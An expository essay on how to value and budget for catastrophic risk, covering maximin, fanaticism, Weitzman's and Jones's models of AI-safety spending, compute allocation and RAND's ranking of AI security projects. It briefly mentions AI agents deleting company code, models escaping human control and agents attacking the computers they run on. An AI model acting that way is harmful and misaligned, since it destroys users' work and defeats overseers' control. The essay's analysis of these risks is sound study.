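Maximin can justify spending nothing on a severe risk, even though it seems to demand unlimited spending. This fault is less familiar but matters more for ranking fixes. The test case assumed that the fix removes the only threat to humanity. If an unrelated pandemic could still kill everyone, the worst outcome is the same with or without the fix, so maximin gives no reason to buy it even for a dollar. It also gives no reason to cut a catastrophe's probability from 10% to 0.1%, because the worst outcome is still possible.

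The precautionary principle, a looser rule with a similar purpose, in its strong form tells regulators to act against a possible serious harm even when the evidence is uncertain, and to leave cost aside. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection is that precautions create risks too. Nuclear power reduces the risk of climate change but can cause accidents, and carbon dioxide stored underground may escape. A regulator who applied the strong principle consistently would have to forbid both using nuclear plants, because of the accidents, and doing without them, because of the climate. Weitzman raises the same worry about his own theorem, asking whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

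A precaution can create more danger than it removes. For example, if the $10 billion in the test case paid for rockets that could push an asteroid away from Earth, someone might use them to push one towards it. If the chance of this were one in 100 million, the rockets would add ten times as much risk as they removed. Similarly, cost matters because money spent on one precaution is not available for others.

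Sunstein supports a limited form of precaution. Under his catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, regulators would pay special attention to the worst risks, even when they can't estimate the probabilities reliably, and would buy a margin of safety as people buy insurance. The size of the margin depends on its cost and on the risks it creates. Sunstein finds maximin most reasonable when the probabilities are unknown, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it requires no extreme sacrifice, so cost still affects the decision.

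### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

The test case counted only people alive today. If the catastrophe would also prevent a trillion future lives, each worth $10 million, the expected loss is about $10 billion and the fix breaks even. With a thousand trillion future lives, the fix is worth $10 trillion. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should not base their spending on such totals, but this leaves open the philosophical question of whether the reasoning is sound.

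*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for fanaticism, the view that for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, there is some prize so large that a gamble on winning it is better than the certain benefit. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states the matching view for disasters, that even a slight reduction in the chance of an extremely bad outcome can justify a significant sacrifice.

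Wilkinson's stepwise argument, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. A gamble that multiplies that chance by 0.999999 but would save vastly more lives seems better still. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each option is better than the one before, this last gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

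Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that the steps together imply it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2024) shows that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is therefore reckless, timid or non-transitive.

Under a reckless theory, society should buy the fix at any price if the possible loss is large enough. Wilkinson imagines a malaria charity that can save a life for $2,000. At that price, $10 billion would save 5 million people, but a reckless society would let them die and spend the money on a fix that almost certainly makes no difference. It would also have trouble deciding which tiny chance to act on. One of those 5 million people might go on to prevent a larger catastrophe, and nobody can show that the chance of this is less than one in a billion, so the decision would depend on the figures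 people know least about.

People who hold a timid theory reject one of the steps, for example by setting a maximum on how bad any outcome can be. If the maximum is $80,000 trillion, society should pay no more than $80 million for the fix, however many future people the scenario includes. The drawback is that further losses hardly count near the maximum. Someone with a timid theory could prefer a 90% chance of saving 2 million people to saving 1 million for certain, but prefer the certain option when both numbers of people are a billion times larger. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent because the two choices have the same structure. If past lives count towards the maximum, the right choice today could also depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

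Someone who holds a non-transitive theory can accept every step and still reject the conclusion, but can't rank the fixes. If fix A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then whichever one an agency with money for only one chooses, another would have been better.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring any probability below a threshold. The usual defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions to expect a one-in-a-billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed.

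That reply works only if society can afford enough gambles. With a million separate one-in-a-billion risks, the chance that any of them happens is about 1 in 1,000. Removing all of them at $10 billion each would cost $10,000 trillion, or about a hundred years of world consumption at $100 trillion a year. Society could buy only a small fraction of the fixes, and those would almost certainly prevent nothing.

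It is hard to say where the threshold should be. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put it at 1 in 10,000, so he would have ignored the risk in the test case. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is low enough for the risk to count. The result also depends on how people divide risks, as it did in Hammitt's example of air pollution. A yearly chance of 1 in a billion is about 1 in 10 million over a century. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, an agency that assessed the risk one year at a time would always ignore it, but one that assessed it over a whole century would not.

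Ignoring risks below a probability threshold does not limit spending on risks just above it. If losses have no maximum, a tiny increase in probability that takes a risk over the threshold could raise the justified spending from nothing to any amount. Wilkinson considers this sensitivity to tiny differences even more absurd than fanaticism.

Wilkinson's most elaborate argument against such views concerns a Bronze Age civilisation in the Indus Valley. Suppose someone prefers a safe option to a long shot, and is also very unsure how much good or bad happened in that civilisation. When this uncertainty has the right form, adding it to both options makes the long shot better, because the long shot is then more likely than the safe option to reach any given level of total value. Yet the person knows that they would prefer the safe option again after doing historical research, whatever it revealed.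 Russell finds the argument unconvincing as it stands, because the general principle behind it is also inconsistent with fanaticism.

Two papers take less definite positions. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that always refusing long shots conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some options have no ranking, which would leave society free to buy the fix or not. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further and argues that people can reasonably set formal decision theory aside when the values are huge. Both positions avoid the paradox, but an agency that adopts either still needs another way to divide its budget.

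Of these views, only recklessness supports buying the fix whatever it costs, and only if losses have no maximum. The objections to timidity are serious, but they concern losses far larger than the death of everyone alive, so they will rarely apply in practice to an agency that sets a very high maximum.

### Starting with the consequences

Some engineers leave probability out because it is hard to estimate. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering for companies that run power grids, pipelines and water systems. These companies have little history of devastating attacks to go on, and attackers can change targets when defences change. The method therefore assumes that a skilled, well-funded attacker will get into the company's network.

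In the first of four phases, the company lists events that would stop it from doing its essential work. It scores the severity of each one using factors such as the size of the area affected, how long the event would last and whether people would be hurt, and keeps only the worst few. In the second phase, engineers map the equipment, software and suppliers involved in each event. In the third, they work out step by step how an attacker could cause each event. In the fourth, they design protections that would block the attack, preferring physical changes that an attacker can't undo from a computer.

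In 2007, the laboratory's researchers showed why physical protection matters by wrecking a large diesel generator with commands that repeatedly connected it to the grid out of step. A separate relay can prevent this by blocking the connection when the generator is out of step, even if an attacker controls the rest of the network.

The company considers cost again in the fourth phase, when it compares ways of blocking the attack. Suppose losing its generators would cost $2 billion, and it could either replace every digital controller for $200 million or install relays for $500,000. To break even, the controllers would have to reduce the attack's probability by 10 percentage points, but the relays by only 0.025 points. If both would stop the attack, the company should choose the relays over the controllers, and it can do so without knowing the attack's probability. When an attack needs several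 steps, engineers can also look for the step that is cheapest to block reliably.

Impact-first ranking works better here than in the earlier table of five risks because the company ranks events by severity only to decide which ones to study, and it can still turn down a fix that costs too much. But the ranking leaves out probability, which the company needs to decide whether the last protection on the list is worth buying. The company can also miss a moderate event that happens often and does more damage in total than a rare, severe one.

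### The highest price that severity can justify

Weitzman's own model gives a finite answer once it includes a limit on the possible loss. He compares the end of civilisation to the death of one person. Studies suggest that people value their own lives at very roughly 100 times their yearly consumption, and he assumes that the figure for civilisation, λ, is higher. If the catastrophe has probability *p* and η is 2, the largest share of its consumption that society should pay to remove the risk is

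λ*p* ÷ (1 + λ*p*).

The table applies this to Weitzman's example of a 1-in-200 risk and to the test case, again using $100 trillion a year for world consumption.

| Value of civilisation, in years of consumption (λ) | Most to pay for removing a 1-in-200 risk | Most to pay for removing a one-in-a-billion risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | $10 million |
| 1,000 | 83% | $100 million |
| 100,000 | 99.8% | $10 billion |
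| 1 billion | almost 100% | $50 trillion |

With λ at 1,000, society should be willing to give up most of what it consumes to remove the 1-in-200 risk, but only a millionth of it to remove the one-in-a-billion risk. The $10 billion fix becomes worthwhile only when λ reaches about 100,000. Nobody knows the right value of λ, and Weitzman worries about how much the result depends on it. But for any fixed λ, there is a limit to what society should pay to remove a risk, and that limit falls as the risk becomes less likely.

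Weitzman worries much less about a large asteroid than about extreme climate change, although either could be catastrophic, because he thinks the asteroid is thousands of times less likely. He writes that the key economic questions for any catastrophe with a fat tail are how much it would cost to thin the tail and how much of the risk that would remove. These are the two quantities used to calculate risk reduction per unit cost. Even a society that would pay 83% of its consumption to remove a risk should first check whether another fix would remove it for 5%, because it could spend the difference on reducing another catastrophic risk.

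## How much is it worth spending to reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

To compare the cost of AI safety with the lives it might save, economists convert the lives to dollars using the value of a statistical life, the source of the earlier figure of $10 million a life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This value measures how people treat small risks to themselves, not what anyone should pay to save a particular person.

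A person's willingness to pay for a small cut in risk is the size of the cut times this value, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000.

This is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. It isn't absurd, because the money buys a better chance of living for perhaps forty more years, and people could spread the payments over many of those years. But 1% is far larger than the risks in most of the studies behind the $10 million, and people can't always pay proportionally more as a risk grows.

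### The break-even reduction for 1% of GDP

Suppose the United States spent $310 billion a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, about 1% of its GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so

break-even reduction = $310 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.00009.

The spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. Each American would pay about $910 for that reduction. The value of a statistical life is more reliable here than for a 1% risk, because workers in dangerous jobs face yearly risks of roughly this size.

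Each year's spending has to produce its own reduction in risk, so a ten-year programme has to remove about 0.09 percentage points in total. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone during the decade, the programme must remove about 9% of the risk, and if the chance is 0.1%, it must remove 91%. If the chance is below 0.09%, even eliminating the risk would not be worth the price.

This calculation includes only American lives. Including all 8 billion people at the same value per life would make the break-even reduction about 24 times smaller. The calculation also leaves out disasters that kill fewer people. If the programme worked only against a disaster that would kill a tenth of the population, it would have to lower the probability of that disaster by 0.9 percentage points over the ten years to break even.

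### Leaving out future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often argue for the same spending by counting the people who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. Shulman and Thornley show that the spending is justified even without counting those people.

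Shulman and Thornley also think the longtermist argument would require too much spending. A measure that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion if only living Americans count. Counting the thousand trillion future lives in the earlier example raises that to $10,000 trillion, more than 300 years of US output. A government that accepted this would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk, which they think rules the argument out for a democracy. They want longtermists to aim for a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis instead.

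Longtermists who agree to let cost-benefit analysis set government spending give up some of the spending they would want for the sake of the distant future. A government that follows this analysis stops spending when another dollar would bring its own citizens less than a dollar of benefit, and accepts the remaining risk.

### Jones's model

A break-even calculation can show whether a given amount is worth spending, but not which amount is best. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to find the best amount in a paper that went through several drafts in 2025. The March draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), gives the fullest account of his model.

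Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity. That was about $3,400 per person, while avoiding the risk was worth $30,000 per person. Jones doesn't think 4% was necessarily the right amount, but the response shows that people will accept large costs to reduce a risk of this size.

In the model, AI has a single chance of killing everyone, at the end of a period of *T* years. Let *p* be that chance if nobody spends anything, *f* the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and *h* the share of this removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year, then

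risk = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *p* × (1 − *h*)^(*sT*).

In the baseline, *p* is 1%, *f* and *h* are both 50%, and *T* is ten years. Half the risk, 0.5 percentage points, cannot be removed. Spending 10% of GDP each year for ten years, or one year's GDP in total, halves the other 0.5 points and lowers the total risk to 0.75%.

As in Gordon and Loeb's model, society should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Jones values the life that people would have left after ten years at about 122 years of consumption, written here as *V*. With risk aversion (η) at 2, the condition for the best *s* is

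*T* × *k* × *f* × *p* × *V* × (1 − *h*)^(*sT*) = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)²,

where *k* is −log(1 − *h*), or 0.69 in the baseline. The left side is the value of the safety that a little more spending buys, which falls as society removes the risk. The right side is the value of the lost consumption, which rises as people get poorer. With no spending, the left side is 4.2 and the right side is 1, so it is worth starting. They meet at 1.41, when *s* is 15.8%.

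Jones repeats the calculation with other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
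| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best amount to zero.

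### An error in the baseline

These percentages are too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By the model's own values, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 1.2 years of GDP. The spending removes a third of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so it costs nearly four times as much as the benefit is worth.

The *T* on the left side of the condition is a mistake. With it, the left side counts the safety bought by all ten years of spending, while the right side counts the consumption lost in only one of those years. Without the *T*, the left side starts at 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety and the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount is also zero in most of the simulations and in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5%.

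Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile, because the baseline makes the very pessimistic assumption that halving the removable risk would take a whole year's US output, about $31 trillion. The next table shows the best yearly spending, as a share of GDP, for different levels of initial risk and different costs of halving the removable part. The figures are calculated with the error corrected and Jones's other baseline values unchanged.

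| Total cost of halving the removable risk | Initial risk 0.1% | Initial risk 1% | Initial risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| $3.1 trillion | 0 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| $310 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend never rises much above 2% of GDP a year, however well the spending works. Spending that barely reduces the risk isn't worth much, and society needs only a little of the kind that works very well. Gordon and Loeb's limit of 37% of the expected loss applies here because risk falls with spending in the same way as in one version of their model. Eliminating the half of a 1% risk that spending can remove is worth about 6% of GDP a year for ten years, and 37% of that is 2.2%.

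Nobody has measured *h* or *f*. Jones chose 50% for each and tried a wide range around it, which is a reasonable way to explore a model but provides no evidence about what safety research achieves. A shorter calculation in the paper has the same weakness. It gets 1.8% of GDP by multiplying a 1% risk by a life worth 180 years of consumption and by 0.01, which assumes that raising spending by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. In January 2025, Jones called spending at least that much "likely optimal", but by March he had changed this to "could be optimal". Counting the cost of all ten years would reduce the figure to about 0.2%.

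The abstract changed in the same direction. The January version described investing at least 1% of GDP a year as "optimal" in most scenarios, while the final book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, says it "can be justified" in most of them. The chapter suggests 5% of GDP a year for a risk that materialises within two decades. Twenty years of spending at that rate comes to $85,000 a person, so the programme would have to cut a 1% risk by 0.85 percentage points to break even. Spending 5% is therefore close to the most that would be worthwhile for an almost perfect fix.

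### Disasters short of extinction

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of the research institute RAND used break-even analysis in October 2025. According to RAND, they worked out what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. Jackson says in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that they drew on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

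The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the incident. A $10 billion programme would break even if it prevented ten incidents that cost $1 billion each, or if it lowered the probability of a $1 trillion incident by one percentage point. A reduction of 0.0003 percentage points would be enough if the incident would kill every American.

Small incidents are an easier basis for spending decisions than catastrophes, because people can count them. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a regular feature of the economy, as autonomous systems act quickly inside already complicated networks. Some have already happened, including cases in which AI agents deleted a company's code. If such accidents become common, better safeguards could recover much of their cost by preventing ordinary losses, and any reduction in the risk of extinction would be a further benefit. This argument applies only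 to safeguards that help against both. A backup of a company's code limits the damage when an agent deletes it, but does little about an AI system that escapes human control.

Another RAND study, from March 2026, used break-even analysis to examine a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the study tested whether the investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

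### Disputed probabilities

Jones's 1% is lower than the typical AI researcher's estimate. In a survey Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI among more than 2,500 researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But Jones's model uses the risk over the next decade or so, and most of the survey's questions had no such limit. The questions also covered a permanent loss of human power, which people might survive.

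Other experts think extinction is much less likely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argues that killing everyone would be hard even for an AI that was trying to. This objection applies most strongly to calculations that count only extinction. An attack that killed one person in ten would not have to reach every remote island, and it would still be among the worst events in history.

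Better estimates might come from insurers. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have no record of past losses, so their figures would still be judgements. But they would have to specify the damages and probability of a particular scenario, which is easier to criticise than a single number for the end of the world. The exercise is poorly suited to extinction itself, because no insurer would survive to pay claims.

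### The benefits of AI that safety might delay

Safety spending seems harder to justify if it slows AI down, because AI may also save lives. In a presentation in November 2025, Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how large a chance society should accept. The answer is 33% if η is 1, but 2% or less if η is 2 or 3, because people who are already well off then gain little from more consumption and would rather live longer to enjoy what they have.

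Jones finds that even a society with η at 3 should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would cure enough diseases to cut death rates in half. People alive today care about their total risk of dying, so a lower risk of dying from diseases like cancer can offset a higher risk of being killed by AI.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for delaying AI. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 0.9% of the population. If AI would halve that rate, each year of delay means about 1.5 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of everyone's death by about 0.45 percentage points to save as many people. That is fifty times the reduction needed to justify a year of spending 1% of GDP. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm of delay, because most people who die each year are old and would have had fewer years left than the average victim of a catastrophe. It also assumes that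 the cures would arrive as soon as the AI did.

This is an argument against slowing AI down for small gains in safety, but a weak one against research that can be done alongside other work. Whether safety research slows a developer depends largely on where the research gets its resources.

### Taking computing power from customers or from research

AI developers divide a limited stock of chips among serving customers, building more capable models and making those models safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, October 2026, revised November 2026) models and compares two ways to give safety a larger share. Developers can provide less service to customers, or they can slow capability research.

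Gan begins with a developer that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. The developer takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the best human experts, and it faces two kinds of danger in that time. One builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to escape control or be misused. The other comes from each increase in capability, however long the increase takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers both dangers.

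Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level, and customers wait longer for the finished AI and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. Progress slows by a smaller proportion than the cut, so halving the research share reduces the pace only to about 71% of what it was.

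Which source of computing power to draw on therefore depends on who uses the chips once the AI is finished. If customers would then get more than about 63.5% of the computing power, delay would hurt them a lot, and they would lose less by giving up some service now. If they would get less, capability research should give up some computing power too. The answer also depends on what share of a developer's spending already goes to research, because taking a little from a large share causes little delay. According to Gan, one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, customers lose less if the computing power comes from capability research, even if they could use every chip it later released.

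In the main example, customers give up services worth about two months of what they would have received during the 18 months, and the developer does more of the extra safety work early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, because each chip is worth less to them while the models are weaker.

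The two results are more alike than they look, because *H*, the total danger over the whole period, falls by about half in both. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The halving follows from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, just as Jones's results follow from *h*. Gan presents the probabilities as a scenario based on other people's judgements of the risk, not as estimates. The model is more useful for deciding who should pay and when than for deciding how much.

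### Spending that buys no safety

The most damaging objection to a large budget is that much of it might achieve nothing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) asks how much risk Jones assumed each dollar would remove. The commenter fears that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, and points out that people who work on reducing AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

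A programme's cost is much harder to justify if the programme might increase the risk. Suppose a ten-year programme that costs 1% of GDP a year has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected reduction is 0.04 points, less than half of the 0.09 points needed to justify the cost. If the chance of harm were 20%, the expected reduction would be 0.12 points and the programme would be worth funding.

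Spending on AI safety can do harm when the work it funds also makes AI more capable. Gan finds that a developer loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capability. If it does, the developer needs to find out how large that effect is, because it changes what each plan costs.

Laws and regulations are also uncertain investments. In RAND's early 2025 study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts on AI technology and policy answered three rounds of questions about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the study went on. They were judging the measures' feasibility and desirability, so their doubts don't show that the measures would fail if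 a government adopted them, but do suggest that a government could put a lot of effort into rules that never take effect.

Economists have trouble measuring the value of research even in fields with long records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development* (2026) describes estimates of the return on federal research, which vary wildly with the method and data. The value of research on preventing an event that has never happened is even harder to measure.

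### What is being spent now

Current spending is so far below 1% of GDP that these doubts matter less to the present decision than they might seem to. Jones has said the $310 billion figure is far more than anything now being spent, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). That figure is about twice what the US government spends on all research and development, nearly $150 billion a year.

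There is no reliable total for spending on AI safety, but published figures give some idea of its scale. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That covers AI research for every purpose, so civilian federal spending on safety research must be lower. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

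About 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI funding goes to making systems robust and about 2% to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*. If the same shares held for the whole $3.3 billion, the two fields would receive about $260 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $310 billion that makes up 1% of GDP. This leaves out military research, charities and the developers themselves, whose safety work may well cost more. OpenAI, for example, promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI over four years, though the promise doesn't show how much it actually spent.

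An extra $3.3 billion a year would break even if it lowered every American's chance of dying by one in a million. That is the same risk reduction per dollar as 1 in 11,000 for $310 billion. It should be easier to achieve with the smaller sum, because a government that adds a few billion can choose the most promising projects and the best available researchers, while one that adds $310 billion would soon run out of both.

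## Which AI safety work gets funded under each ranking?

Funders get very different lists of the most promising projects depending on how they rank them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked 68 projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and only one made both top tens. Most of the team worked at RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. AI security includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft, and containing AI agents that attack the computers they run on.

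### How the experts scored the projects

The researchers used five interviews to draw up a first list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added their own ideas and then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated how much effort each project would take, including both money and organisational difficulty. Two researchers then used public sources to count the serious attempts already under way.

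Gekker and colleagues converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counts against a project. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

The 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value.

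The experts rated the importance of each project, not of the danger it addresses, so importance here is closer to risk reduction than to severity. Cost-effectiveness is a form of risk reduction per unit cost that also accounts for other people's work.

### Documents or hardware

The table shows some of the leading projects on each measure.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
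| Public hub of security guides and training material | 8.75 | 2.29 (1st) |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Specifications for simulated attacks on AI systems | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI labs | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
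| Confidential computing | 42.73 (4th) | 0.02 |

The importance list includes confidential computing, which is hardware that protects weights, code and data while a computer is using them. It also includes a tamper-proof module for storing weights, research on writing secure code with AI, and joint public and private investment. A funder that followed this list would pay for engineering and press governments to act. A funder that chose the ten most cost-effective projects instead would mostly pay for documents, such as standards, playbooks and an agreed set of terms.

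Documents are cheap to produce, but they remove no risk until somebody uses them. For example, a standard for protecting model weights may be of little use until someone builds hardware that meets it. The formula scores each project separately, so it does not account for such dependencies.

By the printed scores, the auditing protocols are the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. According to the appendix, a risk management framework for AI agents was also in both top tens, but it ranked eleventh for importance. The published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities omits the auditing protocols, although they ranked second, and the omission is noted only in the appendix.

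An overlap of one doesn't show that cheap projects tend to be unimportant. If the two rankings were unrelated, two top tens drawn from 68 projects would share about 1.5 projects on average (10 × 10 ÷ 68). Gekker and colleagues also print scores for only 20 projects, nearly all of which made one of the top tens. This selection makes importance and cost-effectiveness look opposed, because a project that scored badly on one generally had to score well on the other to be included. The other 48 projects might show a different pattern.

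### How much one rating can change

The printed averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to work out how the experts voted on some projects. For the resource hub, only one set of ratings fits: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. After conversion these add up to 100 + 10 + 5 + 0 − 10 = 105, and dividing by the 12 raters gives an importance of 8.75. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness 0.33, moving it from first place to outside the top ten.

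Three other projects in the cost-effectiveness top ten also each received a single 5, which accounted for at least 65% of the project's importance. They are the incident response playbooks, the agreed set of terms and an analysis of how AI capabilities might affect society.

The steep scale is also why the deterrence strategy ranked first for importance. Nine experts rated the strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Eleven rated confidential computing, giving it four 5s and seven 4s. On the original scale, confidential computing averages 4.4 and the deterrence strategy 4.0, which would put the strategy behind at least six other projects.

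A steep scale is reasonable if experts think the best projects are ten times as valuable as the next best, and Cox's simulations showed how much people can lose by using crude scores. But a steep scale needs more raters than a gentle one, because each rating of 5 affects the result so much. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

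### Too hard or too crowded

The cost-effectiveness formula divides a project's importance by the product of effort and crowding. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness recovers that product, which is about 4 for the resource hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing, a factor of roughly 500. Importance varies by a factor of only about five across the printed projects, so the cost-effectiveness ranking mostly reflects effort and crowding.

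The published tables don't separate how difficult the work is from how much of it others are already doing, although the two call for different decisions. If confidential computing scores 0.02 because it is difficult, a funder with a lot of money might still be right to pay for it, but if the reason is that many companies are already working on it, that funder should probably fund something else.

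Counting existing efforts gives a large company's programme the same weight as a small team's project, and it misses secret work in industry and government. Dividing the value equally among groups also measures the average group's contribution, but a funder needs to know what one more group would add. A sixth glossary adds almost nothing after five good ones, but a sixth group working on chip security may add as much as the first did if each group secures a different kind of chip.

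Three of the authors also have a financial interest in the results because they work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks and security assessments. Projects to set standards for those services came second and third for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers helped design the method, though the experts at the workshop supplied the importance ratings. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method favoured the company.

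### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders had been adjusting for crowding long before this study. Around 2013, Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for choosing among problems at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is now the largest funder of AI safety. Its *Cause Selection* describes the framework's three criteria informally. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness is how little attention others give it, and tractability is whether a funder has a clear way to make progress.

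In 2014, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the criteria exact definitions for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on their careers:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out. If the good consists of removing risk, this is the risk reduction per unit cost.

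For example, suppose the world spends $200 million a year on a problem, and solving 1% of the problem would prevent $2 billion of harm. Suppose also that spending 1% more, or $2 million, would solve another 0.05% of it. That would prevent 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million of harm, or $50 for each extra dollar spent.

The arithmetic is sound, but people often score the three criteria separately and then combine the scores, which causes trouble if the criteria overlap. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of a problem solved when the world spends *x*, and *P*′(*x*) the share that one more dollar would solve. Apart from the conversion to percentages,

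tractability × neglectedness = [*x* × *P*′(*x*)] × [1 ÷ *x*] = *P*′(*x*).

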